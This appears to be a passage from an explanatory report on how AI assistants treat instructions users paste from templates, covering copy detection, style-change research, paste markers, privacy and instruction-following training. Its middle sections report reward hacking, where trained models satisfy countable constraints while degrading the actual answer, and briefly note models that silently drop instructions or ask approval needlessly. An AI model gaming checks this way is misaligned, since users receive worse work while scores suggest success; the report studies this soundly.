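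### Assuming the wrong kind of speaker

An assistant could also wrongly assume that a user is trying to tell it something. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, studied this mistake with robots that learn from watching people. They call a person "literal" if she just does what she wants to do, and "pedagogic" if she acts to teach the robot what she wants.

In their example, a robot knows that people may walk on the pavement and is trying to learn whether it may also walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take either route, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that grass is allowed, then sees someone take the pavement. If it assumes she is literal, it lowers that probability to one third. If it assumes she is teaching, it concludes that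 grass is forbidden, which may be wrong if she was only walking to work.

Milli and Dragan proved that, in any task where the person and the robot share the same payoff, a pair with a teaching person does at least as well as a pair with a literal person. With either kind of person, a robot that expects the right behaviour does at least as well as one that expects the wrong behaviour. So a robot that mistakes literal behaviour for teaching never does better than one that mistakes teaching for literal behaviour. The result doesn't show which mistake loses more compared with guessing correctly, because the two mistakes involve different people.

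They then tested the robots on demonstrations from 60 people who had moved through small grid worlds, some to earn points for themselves and some to teach a learner. As the theory predicted, the robot built to learn from teachers did worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. Surprisingly, it also did no better than the literal robot with people who were trying to teach. One reason may be that these people didn't all teach in the way the pedagogic model describes. The literal model better described 89.7 percent of the people who weren't teaching, but the pedagogic model better described only 70.0 percent of those who were.

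An assistant that treats every line of a paste as a deliberate message resembles the robot that expects teaching. It finds a reason for the baker's seven headings, when she had merely failed to remove them. To that extent, the result is evidence against reading too much into copied wording, but it does not support carrying out every line literally. Milli and Dragan's "literal" robot draws weaker conclusions from what it sees, whereas an assistant that carries out every line acts as if it had drawn strong ones.

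The proof doesn't extend to copying, though, because even the literal person in it acts on her own wishes, so her route is always some evidence of what she wants. The baker's seven headings reflect somebody else's wishes, so their presence may be almost no evidence of what the baker wants.

Milli and Dragan gave the robot a model that predicted people's demonstrations better, but the robot did not get better at inferring their goals. They also proved that better predictions can come with worse inferences about goals. An assistant could likewise become very good at predicting which templates small businesses will paste and still be unable to tell which lines they want.

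## Signs that wording was copied

Precise wording is much weaker evidence of what a user wants if she copied it, so an assistant needs a way to tell copied wording from her own. Usually it can judge only from the text of the message. Some products record what people paste, but they rarely show the record to the model.

### Matches with known texts

The clearest sign of copying is that the same words already exist somewhere else. To catch edited copies as well as exact ones, software often compares shingles, which are short runs of consecutive words of a fixed length. For example, "Use seven headings please" contains two three-word shingles, "use seven headings" and "seven headings please".

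Jaccard similarity measures how far two texts' shingles overlap:

> J = shingles that occur in both texts / all the different shingles in the two texts together

Suppose two ten-word sentences differ only in the last word. That word belongs to only one shingle, so the sentences share seven. Each has one shingle that the other lacks, which makes nine different shingles in all, and J is 7/9, or 0.78. If the sentences differ in a middle word instead, three shingles in each are affected, so they share five out of eleven and J drops to 0.45.

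The baker's template has 24 words and 22 shingles. Her message contains all 22, plus eight more that include her own words, so J is 22/30, or 0.73. If she had only replaced [TOPIC] with "rye bread", J would have been 19/26, also 0.73. Comparing shingles would therefore catch both versions, which the 500-character rule in *Adopt ≠ Adapt* misses.

Jaccard similarity works badly when the user adds a lot of text. If the baker had put a 500-word history of the bakery under the template, J would be about 0.04, even though she had copied the whole template. The share of the template's shingles that appear in her message would be a better measure, because it would still be 100%.

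Comparing a message with every text in a large collection would be slow. A method called MinHash speeds this up by reducing each text to a short list of numbers:

1. Apply a hash function, which turns each shingle into a random-looking number but always gives the same number for the same shingle.
2. Keep only the smallest number.
3. Repeat with, say, 100 different hash functions, to get a list of 100 smallest numbers.
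4. Compare two texts' lists position by position. The share of positions that agree is an estimate of J.

This works because every shingle in the two texts together is equally likely to get the smallest number. The two texts have the same smallest number if the shingle that got it occurs in both, which has probability J. With 100 hash functions, the typical error is √(J(1 − J)/100), or about 0.04 when J is 0.78.

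Software can also avoid comparing most of the lists. It cuts each list into, for example, 20 groups of five numbers and compares only pairs of texts that agree on at least one whole group. A pair does so with probability 1 − (1 − J⁵)²⁰. This is 99.9 percent for the sentences that differ in the last word, 32 percent for those that differ in a middle word, and under 1 percent for two texts with a J of 0.2.

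Naous and colleagues found WildChat's repeated prompts by counting seven-word shingles, which rarely match by chance. But the longer the shingles, the more of them a small edit changes. A ten-word sentence has only four seven-word shingles, and changing the fifth word alters all of them. After removing the templates they had found, Naous and colleagues still measured a 4.19 percent overlap in seven-word shingles between two separate groups of users, which could come from rarer templates or ordinary phrases.

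Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, used a simpler method to thin out WildChat's automated prompts. They grouped prompts with the same first 100 characters, ignoring spacing, and kept at most five from each group. The first 100 characters of the baker's message are all the consultant's, so this rule would group her with other people who left [TOPIC] in place, but it would miss anyone who had filled in the blank.

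All these methods need a collection that contains the source, so they can't find a template that a colleague sent by email. A match also doesn't show who copied from whom, and a short match is weak evidence of copying. Schmidt, Römisch and colleagues (2025) found in *Team "better_call_claude"* that over 10 percent of the sentences in a set of Reddit comments were exact duplicates, some of which occurred more than 3,000 times. The most frequent were automatic notices, such as "I am a bot, and this action was performed automatically." But the data also contained many identical sentences of one or two words, which people no doubt wrote independently. People could likewise write a short instruction such as "Use seven headings" without copying it.

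### Blanks and leftovers

An assistant can notice some signs of copying without a collection to search. The most obvious is the baker's unfilled [TOPIC]. A request for an article about "[TOPIC]" makes no sense as written, so the text around it is almost certainly a template.

Many people who use templates leave no unfilled blanks. The database company ClickHouse offers its customers a library of saved prompts. According to ClickHouse's *Prompts*, blanks in these prompts look like {{name}}, and users enter the missing values before the software inserts the text. An extension for the launcher app Raycast finds prompts on the community site prompts.chat and handles blanks such as ${topic} the same way. Unfilled blanks are therefore mostly a sign that someone copied the template by hand.

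A blank also doesn't show who wrote the template. ClickHouse describes its library as a place for prompts that people type repeatedly, so the user may well be the author. Some blanks are also deliberate. A user may want a letter to customers to begin "Dear [NAME]", and a programmer may be asking how blanks work.

Other leftovers show that the text was written for another occasion. Suppose the consultant's template had included the line "Example topic: project-management software for remote teams", or an instruction to invite readers to book a demo. Neither would fit a page about a loaf, and the assistant could tell from either one what setting the template came from.

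Outdated names can be a sign of copying. A prompt may call a model released in 2026 GPT-4, or give its knowledge cutoff as 2021. A coding request may name a version of a programming language that the rest of the project doesn't use. An old version number alone is weak evidence, because many companies run old software, but it is stronger evidence if an error message in the same conversation comes from a newer version.

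There seem to be no published error rates for any of these leftovers. They can mislead mainly because the assistant knows so little about the user. A line about booking a demo looks like it came from a software company's text, but the baker may have started giving demonstrations of how to shape a loaf.

### Breaks in style

The baker's template is in complete sentences with capitals and full stops, while her own words are a fragment in lower case. A human reader would probably notice where one ends and the other begins, and researchers have tried for years to build software that can too.

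Much of this work comes from PAN, a series of workshops on the analysis of writing style that has run since 2007. Its organisers set a task, release data and compare the systems that teams submit. Since 2016, one recurring task has been to analyse documents by several authors, using only the document being analysed. In the current version, the task is to detect whether the author changes between each pair of neighbouring sentences.

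*Overview of the Multi-Author Writing Style Analysis Task at PAN 2025* (Zangerle, Mayerl and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 contest, in which twelve teams took part. The organisers assembled documents from Reddit comments on news, politics, history and legal advice. In the easy set, a change of author often came with a change of topic. In the hard set, each document kept to one topic and its sentences were similar in style.

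The 2026 contest replaced the comments with fan fiction (stories that reuse characters and settings from existing works), which let the organisers use longer passages on a single topic (Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of PAN 2026*). Sung, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-author style detection with stylistic embeddings*, tested a system on both collections. It combines two language models that represent sentences in different ways. They had trained one of the models to recognise whether two texts share an author.

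| System and data | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no change", Reddit | 0.439 | 0.440 | 0.453 |
| Best 2025 contest entry for each set, Reddit | 0.959 | 0.825 | 0.830 |
| Sung and colleagues, Reddit | 0.958 | 0.858 | 0.844 |
| Sung and colleagues, fan fiction | 1.000 | 0.718 | 0.769 |

These are F1 scores, which combine the share of reported changes that are real with the share of real changes that the system finds. PAN averages the F1 scores for "change" and "no change", and a perfect score is 1. Judging by the scores in the top row, the author changes at only about one sentence boundary in five.

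The fan fiction scores are probably a little too high, because Sung and colleagues tuned the system on the same stories they used to score it. Even so, the medium and hard scores were lower than on Reddit, and the system had about ten times as many fan fiction sentences to learn from. Sung and colleagues suspect that systems did well on Reddit partly by spotting words such as "Yeah" and "Exactly", which often begin a reply to someone else. Chat messages may contain similar cues. People type phrases like "for our website" under a template, and a system trained on such messages might learn to look for them.

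#### Short messages

These results are a poor guide to messages like the baker's. The Reddit sentences average 18 to 20 words and the fan fiction sentences 27 to 30, while the baker's template has four sentences of three to eight words. Longer passages also seem to be easier. In 2024, when authors changed only between paragraphs, the best scores were 0.991, 0.887 and 0.863.

Most prompt templates are instructions, which are also especially hard to separate by author. Sung and colleagues mixed sentences by two to four authors within each of five genres. On posts from a science and technology forum, their best system scored 0.913. On instructions, the scores ranged from 0.609 to 0.694, and every system scored lower than on any other genre. They attribute this to the standardised format and vocabulary of instructions.

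The contest also leaves out sentences completed by filling in a blank, because the rules in PAN's *Multi-Author Writing Style Analysis 2026* (2026) give each sentence a single author. In "Write a 2,000-word article about our new rye bread", the consultant wrote the first five words and the baker filled in the last four.

Research on whether two separate texts share an author also suggests that short messages are harder to judge. *GerAV* (2026), a set of tests for German, found correlations of up to 0.94 between the length of messages and how well systems judged them. It reports that one of the better models kept improving until the texts reached about 500 words, far more than the eight the baker typed.

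*AuthBench* (Huang, Zhang and Cardie, 2026) compared 50 systems on 428,150 texts in ten languages. Given one text and asked to find others by the same author, the best system had a correct text among its top five answers only 25.8 percent of the time. A different system was best at judging whether two texts had the same author, with an error rate of 7.6 percent. But many of the pairs by different authors must have been in different languages, which makes them easy to tell apart. Only 5.7 percent of the texts were as short as ten tokens (the words and word fragments that models process), so the overall figures are weak evidence of how well these systems would do on fragments like hers.

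An assistant could get better at spotting copied wording by comparing a message with the user's earlier ones. In *GerAV*, accuracy was 0.09 higher when systems could use several of an author's messages together. The comparison wouldn't help with a new user, and it would mean keeping a profile of how each person writes.

Looking up the source can work far better than analysing the style. Schmidt and colleagues report that one team in the 2022 contest got a nearly perfect result by finding information about the texts online, which went against the purpose of the contest. An assistant with a search tool would be free to do this.

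#### Whether chat models notice the join

Schmidt and colleagues built a small specialised system that outperformed Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general-purpose model from early 2025, when they gave Claude no examples. Today's models are much stronger, so the result is weak evidence about how they would compare.

Panthi and colleagues tested newer models in a more realistic setting. Each of their 300 examples contained a request to edit a pasted text, the text itself, and a stray remark underneath, such as "I barely slept last night". All 20 models sometimes included the remark's content in the edited text, at rates from 7.7 to 66.7 percent. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, added the bad night to the opening of a technical question. Claude Opus 4.8 made this mistake in 19 percent of cases, and GPT-5.6-sol in 32 percent. A blank line before the remark didn't significantly reduce any model's error rate.

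The mistake was usually more common when the remark suited the pasted text. Claude Opus 4.8 never put a casual remark into edited code, but it included 81 percent of remarks written as code comments. The remarks differed in content as well as form, so style may not fully explain the difference. The baker's own words could also pass for part of the consultant's instructions, which would make it harder to notice where one ends and the other begins.

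The models treated a user's own words as part of the paste, whereas the baker needs the assistant to avoid the opposite mistake of treating pasted text as the baker's own words. The models also weren't asked to point out where the paste ended, which they might have done better. But the experiment suggests that an assistant won't reliably keep the user's words and the pasted text apart without help.

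### What the software records

A chat app can detect when someone pastes text, and the simplest way it could help the model is to mark where that text begins and ends. When Panthi and colleagues tried this, 19 of the 20 models made significantly fewer mistakes. Claude Opus 4.8's mistake rate fell from 19 to 2 percent and GPT-5.6-sol's from 32 to 11.7 percent. Telling the models to leave out anything outside the markers reduced mistakes further, but 16 of the 50 pieces of Python code that Claude Opus 4.8 edited under that instruction had invalid syntax, some because it had copied the markers into the code.

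Claude Code's VS Code chat box now adds marks of this kind, but only to longer pastes. Panthi and colleagues calculate that its threshold would leave 100 of their 300 examples unmarked. The marks also can't show where one text ends and another begins within a single paste. Dictated text and messages that reach a model through a developer's program or from another AI agent carry no record of pasting.

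Some interfaces use a paste record only to tidy the screen. According to the page for *Disable Paste Collapse*, a modification for Claude Code, Claude Code replaces a long paste in the input box with a short label such as "[Pasted text #1]". Dictated text can trigger the same label, so the label isn't proof of pasting. Users of the modification want to read and edit the text before they send it. Hiding the text may also affect what the assistant can infer from a line left in the paste, because people can't delete an unwanted line they never see.

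Other chat apps turn a very long paste into an attachment. Under OpenAI's rules, attachments have no authority by default, so a pasted template might count as an instruction if it is short but only as information if it is long, even if the user's reason for pasting it is the same. She could still make clear in her typed request that she wants the assistant to follow the template.

Prompt libraries can hold better evidence than a paste record. ClickHouse's library shows a saved prompt's author and date in a preview, so it's possible to tell whether the user wrote the prompt or which colleague did. But when the user clicks the button to use the prompt, only the text goes into the message box, and ClickHouse doesn't mention passing the author or date to the model. Raycast's extension can send a community prompt to ChatGPT, Claude and other services, and its description doesn't mention labeling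 the prompt's origin either.

Writing tools sometimes keep a fuller history. Grammarly's Authorship feature labels text as typed, pasted or AI-generated. Google Docs keeps earlier versions of a document, so a paragraph that appears all at once suggests a paste. Copying the finished text into a chatbot doesn't copy these records.

A coding agent can often check version control for signs of copying. Git, the system most programmers use, can show who last changed each line of a file and when. An agent that finds 60 lines of instructions added in a single change has some reason to think they came from elsewhere. But Git records who added the lines to the project, and that person may not have written them.

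### False alarms

Each of these signs can also appear when the user meant every word. Four groups seem especially likely to produce them. The entries in this table are based on reasoning, since nobody appears to have measured them.

| Sign | Expert who writes formally | Person writing in a second language | User's own saved prompt | Request polished by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match with a known text | Possible, from standard phrases | Possible, from textbook phrases | Only if someone has published it | Unlikely |
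| Unfilled blank | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely | Possible, if the AI added one |
| Old model or version name | Possible, if still in use | Possible, if still in use | Likely, if the prompt is old | Unlikely |
| Detail that fits nothing else | Possible, from specialist knowledge | Possible, from a mistranslation | Likely, if the last task was different | Possible, if the AI invented it |
| Break in style | Likely, if a casual note follows | Likely, if part is a translation | Likely | Likely |
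| Record of a paste | Possible, if drafted elsewhere | Likely, if translated elsewhere | Likely | Likely |

Several signs of copying can mislead together when the user is writing in a second language. Suppose a baker from Lisbon writes her instructions in Portuguese, pastes in a machine translation and adds a hurried line in her own English. Every constraint in the paste is hers, but the assistant sees a long passage of flawless prose followed by a clumsy fragment and concludes that somebody else wrote the passage. The paste and the break in style both result from the translation, so an assistant that counts them as independent evidence will be far too confident.

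An engineer who writes specifications for a living may type numbered requirements with exact tolerances and then add "thx, need this by 3". A style detector could wrongly attribute this message to two authors. The engineer is also among those most likely to want each number followed exactly.

Wording that looks copied may come from a prompt the user wrote and saved for an earlier task. She presumably wanted its constraints then, but some may no longer apply. If the baker saved a prompt for her Christmas newsletter and reuses it in March, the instruction to mention mince pies is out of date. The assistant should be more suspicious of lines that depend on the occasion than of those, such as "use British spelling", that would suit anything she writes.

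Requests polished by AI are hard to recognise. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) reports that text written by an AI system has a consistent statistical profile, while text that AI only edited does not. Short texts are also harder to classify. In the tests reported in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), the human texts that the detector wrongly labelled as AI-written averaged 221 words, against 421 for those it got right. The most common length among the mislabelled texts was 34 words, and the baker's entire message has 32.

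Even a good detector's flags would often be wrong if copying were uncommon. Suppose that one message in ten contains a copied instruction, and that a detector flags 90 percent of those messages and 10 percent of the others. Out of 1,000 messages, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag another 90, so half its flags would be wrong. The share of messages that contain copied instructions is unknown, so nobody can say how far to trust such a detector in practice.

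### Copied and meant

A user who is proven to have copied a line may still want the assistant to follow it. People sometimes copy text because the exact words matter. For example, a researcher might paste in a journal's submission rules, which include the line "abstracts must not exceed 250 words". She didn't write that line, but she wants the assistant to obey it because the journal may reject her paper otherwise. A break in style, a match with the journal's website and a paste record would all correctly show that she copied it, but an assistant that took them as permission to write 300 words would harm her.

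The baker might do something similar with an allergen warning from a food safety agency. She could easily write her own, but she pastes the official one because she doesn't trust herself to get it right. The source is a reason to follow this wording more closely, whereas it was a reason for doubt with the consultant's seven headings. Detecting that a line was copied therefore gives the assistant at most part of the answer. It also has to consider where the line came from and why the user might have wanted it.

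The user's edits after pasting would often reveal more than the pasted text, and her timing might too. If she sent a three-page prompt two seconds after pasting it, she probably didn't read it between pasting and sending, though she may have read it on the website first. Models normally receive only the finished message, without the edit history or the timing.

### The privacy cost of paste tracking

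A product could record all of it, but the records most useful for judging endorsement also expose the most about the person. To know what the baker deleted, the company would have to keep text she decided not to send, which might include a customer's phone number she pasted by accident. People generally assume that nobody sees a message until they send it. To know how long she spent reading, the company would have to time her actions.

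When someone copies text from a web page on Windows, the browser can also store the page's address on the clipboard. An assistant that received the address could use it to find the consultant's blog and work out whom the template was for. But the address might also reveal that another user had copied a question from a support forum for people with a particular illness, or from an employer's private site.

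Records of pasting could also put some people at a disadvantage. People who find typing difficult may dictate or assemble their messages from saved phrases, and people who write in a second language may paste from a translator. Assistants that gave less weight to pasted lines would take these users' instructions less seriously for reasons unrelated to what the users want. An employer or teacher who could read the records might see frequent pasting as laziness or cheating.

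Analysing writing style doesn't require reading the user's clipboard, but it has its own privacy risks. Huang and colleagues list account linking and digital forensics among the uses of software that recognises authors. A style profile good enough to distinguish a user's own sentences from a consultant's might also link the user's work account to an anonymous one.

A company can collect much less than this and still help the model. Panthi and colleagues tested markers that showed only where the pasted text began and ended, with no web address, deleted text or timing. A chat app could display these markers to users, who could remove any that were wrong.

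## How current models treat inherited instructions

Unless a chat app marks the pasted part, a model receives the baker's template as an ordinary instruction. Developers have worked hard to make models follow ordinary instructions exactly, including those written for a different model. Many prompts in circulation were written when models needed more forceful directions than they do now.

### Rewards for countable things

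IFEval, a benchmark from 2023, made it easy to test whether a model follows instructions. It uses 25 kinds of constraint that a few lines of code can check, such as a maximum number of sentences. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) report in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* that many leading models scored over 80 percent on it, including some with only two billion parameters. They concluded that most models had learned those 25 kinds of constraint rather than the general skill, so they built a harder benchmark, IFBench, with 58 new kinds, such as writing two statements for every question. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both leading models at the time, scored below 50 percent on it.

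IFBench's prompts partly resemble the baker's message. Each prompt is a real request from WildChat to which the researchers added constraints that the original user hadn't asked for. People checked that the constraints were compatible with the task, but nobody could check whether the user would have wanted them. The score depends only on whether the answer satisfies the constraints.

Pyatkin and colleagues also used such checks for training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out many answers, and training makes the kinds that score well more likely. They took tasks from a public collection and appended up to six randomly chosen constraints to each, leaving out only combinations that contradict each other. A program then scored the answers, roughly like this:

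> reward = sum, over all the constraints, of (1 if the answer satisfies it, 0 if not) × the constraint's weight

This formula doesn't measure how well the answer does the task. If the baker's template came up in such training, a program could count the 2,000 words and the seven headings, but it couldn't easily judge the expert tone and wouldn't check whether the article was about bread. The reward would therefore favour the word count and headings, which she probably cares about least, over the expert tone, which may be why she chose the template.

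As intended, the training raised the scores of Tülu 3, an open model with eight billion parameters, from 82.4 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 28.9 to 45.9 on IFBench. But it also changed how models respond when a constraint conflicts with the task. Asked for a tiramisu recipe that never uses the same word twice, many models break the rule to write a proper recipe, while models with the new training tend to follow the rule and write a worse recipe. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality, Tülu's score fell from 33.5 to 21.3 after the training. Pyatkin and colleagues suggest adding a second reward that reflects which answers people prefer.

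### When the constraint displaces the answer

Much newer models have the same problem. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, had three AI judges rate, from 1 to 10, how well answers dealt with the underlying request. All the models tested scored well on the request alone. Adding IFBench's constraints lowered the ratings, and the biggest drops were among the models that satisfied the constraints best. For example, an explanation from DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 9.33 without a constraint. When a constraint required exactly five numbers, the model's whole answer was "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which scored 2.00 with the judges and full marks on the benchmark.

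Some loss of quality is unavoidable when a model follows certain constraints. For example, nobody can write a good recipe without repeating a word. Yoon and colleagues trained five small model configurations to see whether training makes the loss worse. On average, compliance on IFBench rose from 27 to 45 percent, while the quality rating fell from 4.51 to 2.96. One model's answers shrank from an average of 485 tokens to 152. Ratings fell by 1.26 points even on prompts where the model had already satisfied the constraints before training, so the constraints can't explain the whole loss. The same pattern appears in three pairs of published OLMo 3 models from before and after reinforcement learning, although that training also covered other tasks.

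Yoon and colleagues explain the failure with Bayes' rule. If *x* is the request, *c* the constraints and *y* the answer, the best answer is the one that maximises:

> log P(c | y, x) + log P(y | x)

The first term is high if the answer satisfies the constraints. The second, which the usual reward leaves out, is high if the answer would be a likely reply to the request alone. Adding the second term to the reward didn't work either, because a model then learned to write long, repetitive text, which is easy to predict.

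The CALIF reward compares each answer with two that the model gave before training, one with the constraints and one without. The model gets a small bonus if its new answer satisfies at least one constraint and is at least as likely a reply to the request without constraints as its old constrained answer. It gets nothing if the new answer is more likely than the old unconstrained one, because that suggests padding. With this reward, compliance rose only to 35 percent, but quality stayed at 4.59.

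For the baker, the bare request is something like "write an article for our website about our new rye bread". A model trained with CALIF should be less likely to write a worse article just to fit the headings. But the reward still treats all four constraints as hers, so it would not teach the model to check whether she wants 2,000 words.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training rewards in this kind of detail, so it is unclear how much such rewards explain their models' behaviour.

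### Prompts written for older models

The companies do describe that behaviour in their advice to developers. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* describes the model as reading prompts literally and thoroughly. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* describes its model similarly, especially at low effort settings, where it spends less time on a task. Opus 4.8 doesn't extend an instruction from one item to the next unless prompted to, and it doesn't infer requests that nobody made.

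Old prompts cause more problems when a model follows instructions literally. OpenAI explains that developers used to spell out the process because earlier models needed more help to stay on track. With GPT-5.5, those steps can add noise or make the answers mechanical. OpenAI advises developers to start again from the smallest prompt that does the job, and to reserve words such as ALWAYS and NEVER for rules without exceptions. In *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic gives a similar warning about skills, which are packaged instructions that an agent loads when they seem relevant. It says that skills developers wrote for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Fable 5 and can make its output worse.

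These lines are a special kind of incidental detail. The consultant's 2,000 words served her clients, but a line telling the model to check everything twice may have been there only to correct a fault in a model the user has never used.

A reader would normally take "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool" as a sign that the author cares a great deal about the tool. But some developers wrote that way because earlier models didn't use their tools enough. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* warns that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to the system prompt, so such wording might make them use a tool too often. It recommends a plain "Use this tool when..." instead, but gives no figures for how often the problem occurs.

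The companies' guides, including OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6*, describe side effects for several other kinds of line that people might carry over from an old prompt:

| Line in an older prompt | Newer model | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| "Only report high-severity issues", in a code review | Claude Opus 4.8 | It finds smaller bugs but doesn't report them |
| Check your work before you finish | Claude Opus 5 | It checks too much, which takes longer and uses more tokens |
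| A long block of rules against lists and bold text | Claude Fable 5.1 | It leaves out structure that the content needs |
| Write out your reasoning in the answer | Claude Fable 5 | It refuses, and an older model may take over |
| "Be concise" | GPT-5.6 | Its answers are too short |
| "Ask first", repeated several times | GPT-5.6 | It asks for approval when it doesn't need to |

The code-review line can also mislead people testing the model. Opus 4.8 is better at finding bugs than earlier models, but it may seem worse if it follows "don't nitpick" more strictly than they did. Whoever wrote that line may even have exaggerated because earlier models only partly followed it. If so, someone who copies it now will get a model that follows the exaggerated instruction fully.

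Other inherited instructions have no effect. Anthropic found that telling Claude Fable 5.2 to answer directly without deliberating didn't stop it from thinking, except at low effort. The company's separate guide to that model also covers prompts designed for earlier models, so inherited instructions are evidently still a problem in the newest generation.

#### What happened when developers cut lines

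OpenAI reports that in a sample of its internal coding-agent tests with GPT-5.6, shorter system prompts improved scores by roughly 10 to 15 percent, reduced token use by 41 to 66 percent and lowered costs by 33 to 67 percent. It cautions that results will vary and that developers should treat the ranges as directional. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations.

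These results are good evidence that newer models can do without much of what old prompts contain, but weaker evidence about what users want. For example, one of the passages Anthropic replaced had limited code comments to a single short line. If comments then became longer, a programmer who liked them short would notice, but the results of a test that only runs the code wouldn't change.

Anthropic replaced it with a more flexible instruction for Claude to match the comments, naming and style of the surrounding code, so the target changes with the project. The baker's equivalent would be "about as long as the other pages on our site", which would suit a bakery and a software company equally well.

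Anthropic also advises developers to explain their reasons. Instead of writing just "NEVER use ellipses", it suggests explaining that a text-to-speech engine will read the answer aloud and won't know how to pronounce them. A reason makes an instruction much safer to copy. The consultant's template gives only the number, 2,000 words. If it had added "because long pages rank better in searches", the assistant could have considered whether the baker's page needs to rank.

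### Too many lines

Models don't follow every line of a very long prompt, whoever wrote it. IFScale, a 2025 benchmark, asks models for a report that includes between 10 and 500 required keywords. *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* (2026) re-scored almost 6,000 of these reports, from 24 model configurations. With 10 keywords, every configuration included at least 92 percent of them. With 500, the estimates ranged from 7 to 69 percent. According to *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), the strongest models in the original test held steady up to a point and then declined more sharply. Current models can probably handle more, but these tests don't show how much.

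Following every rule at once is much harder. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which five models broke at least one rule in almost every answer once the number of rules reached 80. This can happen even when a model follows most of the rules. If it follows each rule 95 percent of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will follow all 80 in fewer than 2 percent of its answers.

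Performance can start to drop well before 80. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), nearly all the models complied noticeably less often once a prompt had more than 15 constraints. Users may not find out, because the model raises no error when it drops an instruction. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) gives an example of one answer that silently fails four of eight instructions. Rewriting the combined instructions was an easy fix for smaller models, but the strongest models didn't need it.

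A current model will probably follow all four of the baker's constraints, including any she never noticed, because there are so few. If a user pastes a three-page prompt, the model may miss several lines, and there is no reason to expect those to be the lines the user doesn't care about. It could follow an instruction about bullet points and miss the one about allergens. The keyword tests can't show whether models tend to miss the less important instructions, because every keyword in them is equally arbitrary.

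Typing one's own instructions below the pasted text may help. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* found that Claude and Gemini models complied more often with constraints that came later in the prompt. Not every model did this, and the pattern was irregular even for Claude and Gemini, with very high compliance for the constraint in position 19 and much lower compliance for the one in position 20.

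### Lines that disagree

A user's own words can also contradict the text they copied. Suppose the baker had added "keep it chatty" under a template that asks for an expert tone. Both lines are in her message, so they have the same authority under OpenAI's rules.

In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five small and medium-sized models pairs of opposing roles, such as buyer and seller, without indicating which mattered more. When asked directly whether the two roles were compatible, the models acknowledged a conflict in 72 percent of their answers. But when given an ordinary task, they stated the conflict in only 22 percent, mentioned some tension in another 36 percent, and mentioned none in the remaining 42 percent.

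In 45 percent of cases, the answer followed one role and dropped the other. Another 30 percent were compromises, though about a third of those still leaned to one side. Which role the answers favored depended on the pair. With the buyer and the seller, 48 percent of answers favored the buyer and 14 percent the seller. When one role called for figures and the other for plain language, 22 percent of answers clearly favored plain language and almost none favored figures.

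So a model might settle the baker's contradiction according to its own tendencies, and she would see a finished page with no sign that it had made a choice. More answers dealt with each role in turn when the prompt named the roles separately, and more took one side when it merged their traits into one description. A template that blends several demands into one paragraph may therefore be more likely to lead to a one-sided answer.

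The models in this study often recognised a conflict when asked. *ConInstruct* (2025) also found that models, particularly proprietary ones, were good at detecting conflicts between constraints. A user could therefore paste in a template and ask whether any of its lines contradict her own instructions, but she is unlikely to think of asking if she hasn't read the template.

Lee and colleagues didn't test the largest models, which may react differently. Anthropic looked through transcripts of its own staff using Claude Code and found single requests that contained both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". The system prompt, the skills and the users contradicted one another. Anthropic says Claude can generally work out what the user wants, but has to think harder.

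GPT-6 Astra may instead pause before finishing the work if a skill contains unclear or conflicting guidance, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*. OpenAI describes the model as better than its predecessors at following instructions and more sensitive to the contents of skills and rule files such as AGENTS.md. The company strongly recommends that developers check these files, and suggests telling the model that the user's instructions take precedence over a skill's.

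That works when the copied wording is in a skill and the user's own wording is in the message. It doesn't help the baker, because "the user's instructions" would include both the expert tone and the chatty one. OpenAI also suggests that if a skill makes the model pause or depart from what the user intended, the model should name the file, quote the line responsible, and distinguish what the line requires from its own interpretation. This would suit the baker better, because an assistant that did the same with the template might show her that her instructions included a request for seven headings.

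### What the companies say they want

Anthropic's constitution warns against interpreting instructions too literally or too liberally, and the free-shipping example in OpenAI's Model Spec also calls for more judgement than a literal reading would. Yet both companies' prompting guides describe a recent model as literal. The constitution and the Model Spec set out how the companies want their models to behave, while the guides warn developers about the behaviour they will actually encounter.

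OpenAI's later guides suggest that the gap is narrowing. The company describes GPT-5.6 as better at inferring the user's underlying goal from context. It says GPT-6 Astra fills in missing routine details by itself and asks a question when the answer could change the outcome. For the baker, that would mean a page of sensible length or a short question about whether she really wants 2,000 words. But these are OpenAI's descriptions of its own products, and none of the experiments on instruction-following tested whether a model can tell a constraint the user copied from one the user chose.

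Both companies address text that the user didn't write, but mainly text supplied as material to work on, such as a shared email or a quotation. Neither appears to have a specific rule for a user who pastes in someone else's instructions because she wants the assistant to follow most of them. The Model Spec gives the consultant's lines the same authority as the baker's own, while under the constitution Claude would have to judge what a sensible reading is.

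Anthropic argues that a literal model works well for developers who have tuned their prompts carefully and want predictable results. Those developers have usually tested what each line does, and a model that second-guessed them would be a nuisance. The baker uses the same kind of model but hasn't tested anything, and the [TOPIC] she forgot to fill in is almost the only clue that she isn't one of those developers.

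## Shared prompt templates and the constraints they bring along

Most people who paste a public template haven't tested its lines, but its author often did. Many well-known templates date from the first months after ChatGPT's release, and their lines make the most sense as fixes for problems their authors had at the time.

### A prompt that writes image prompts

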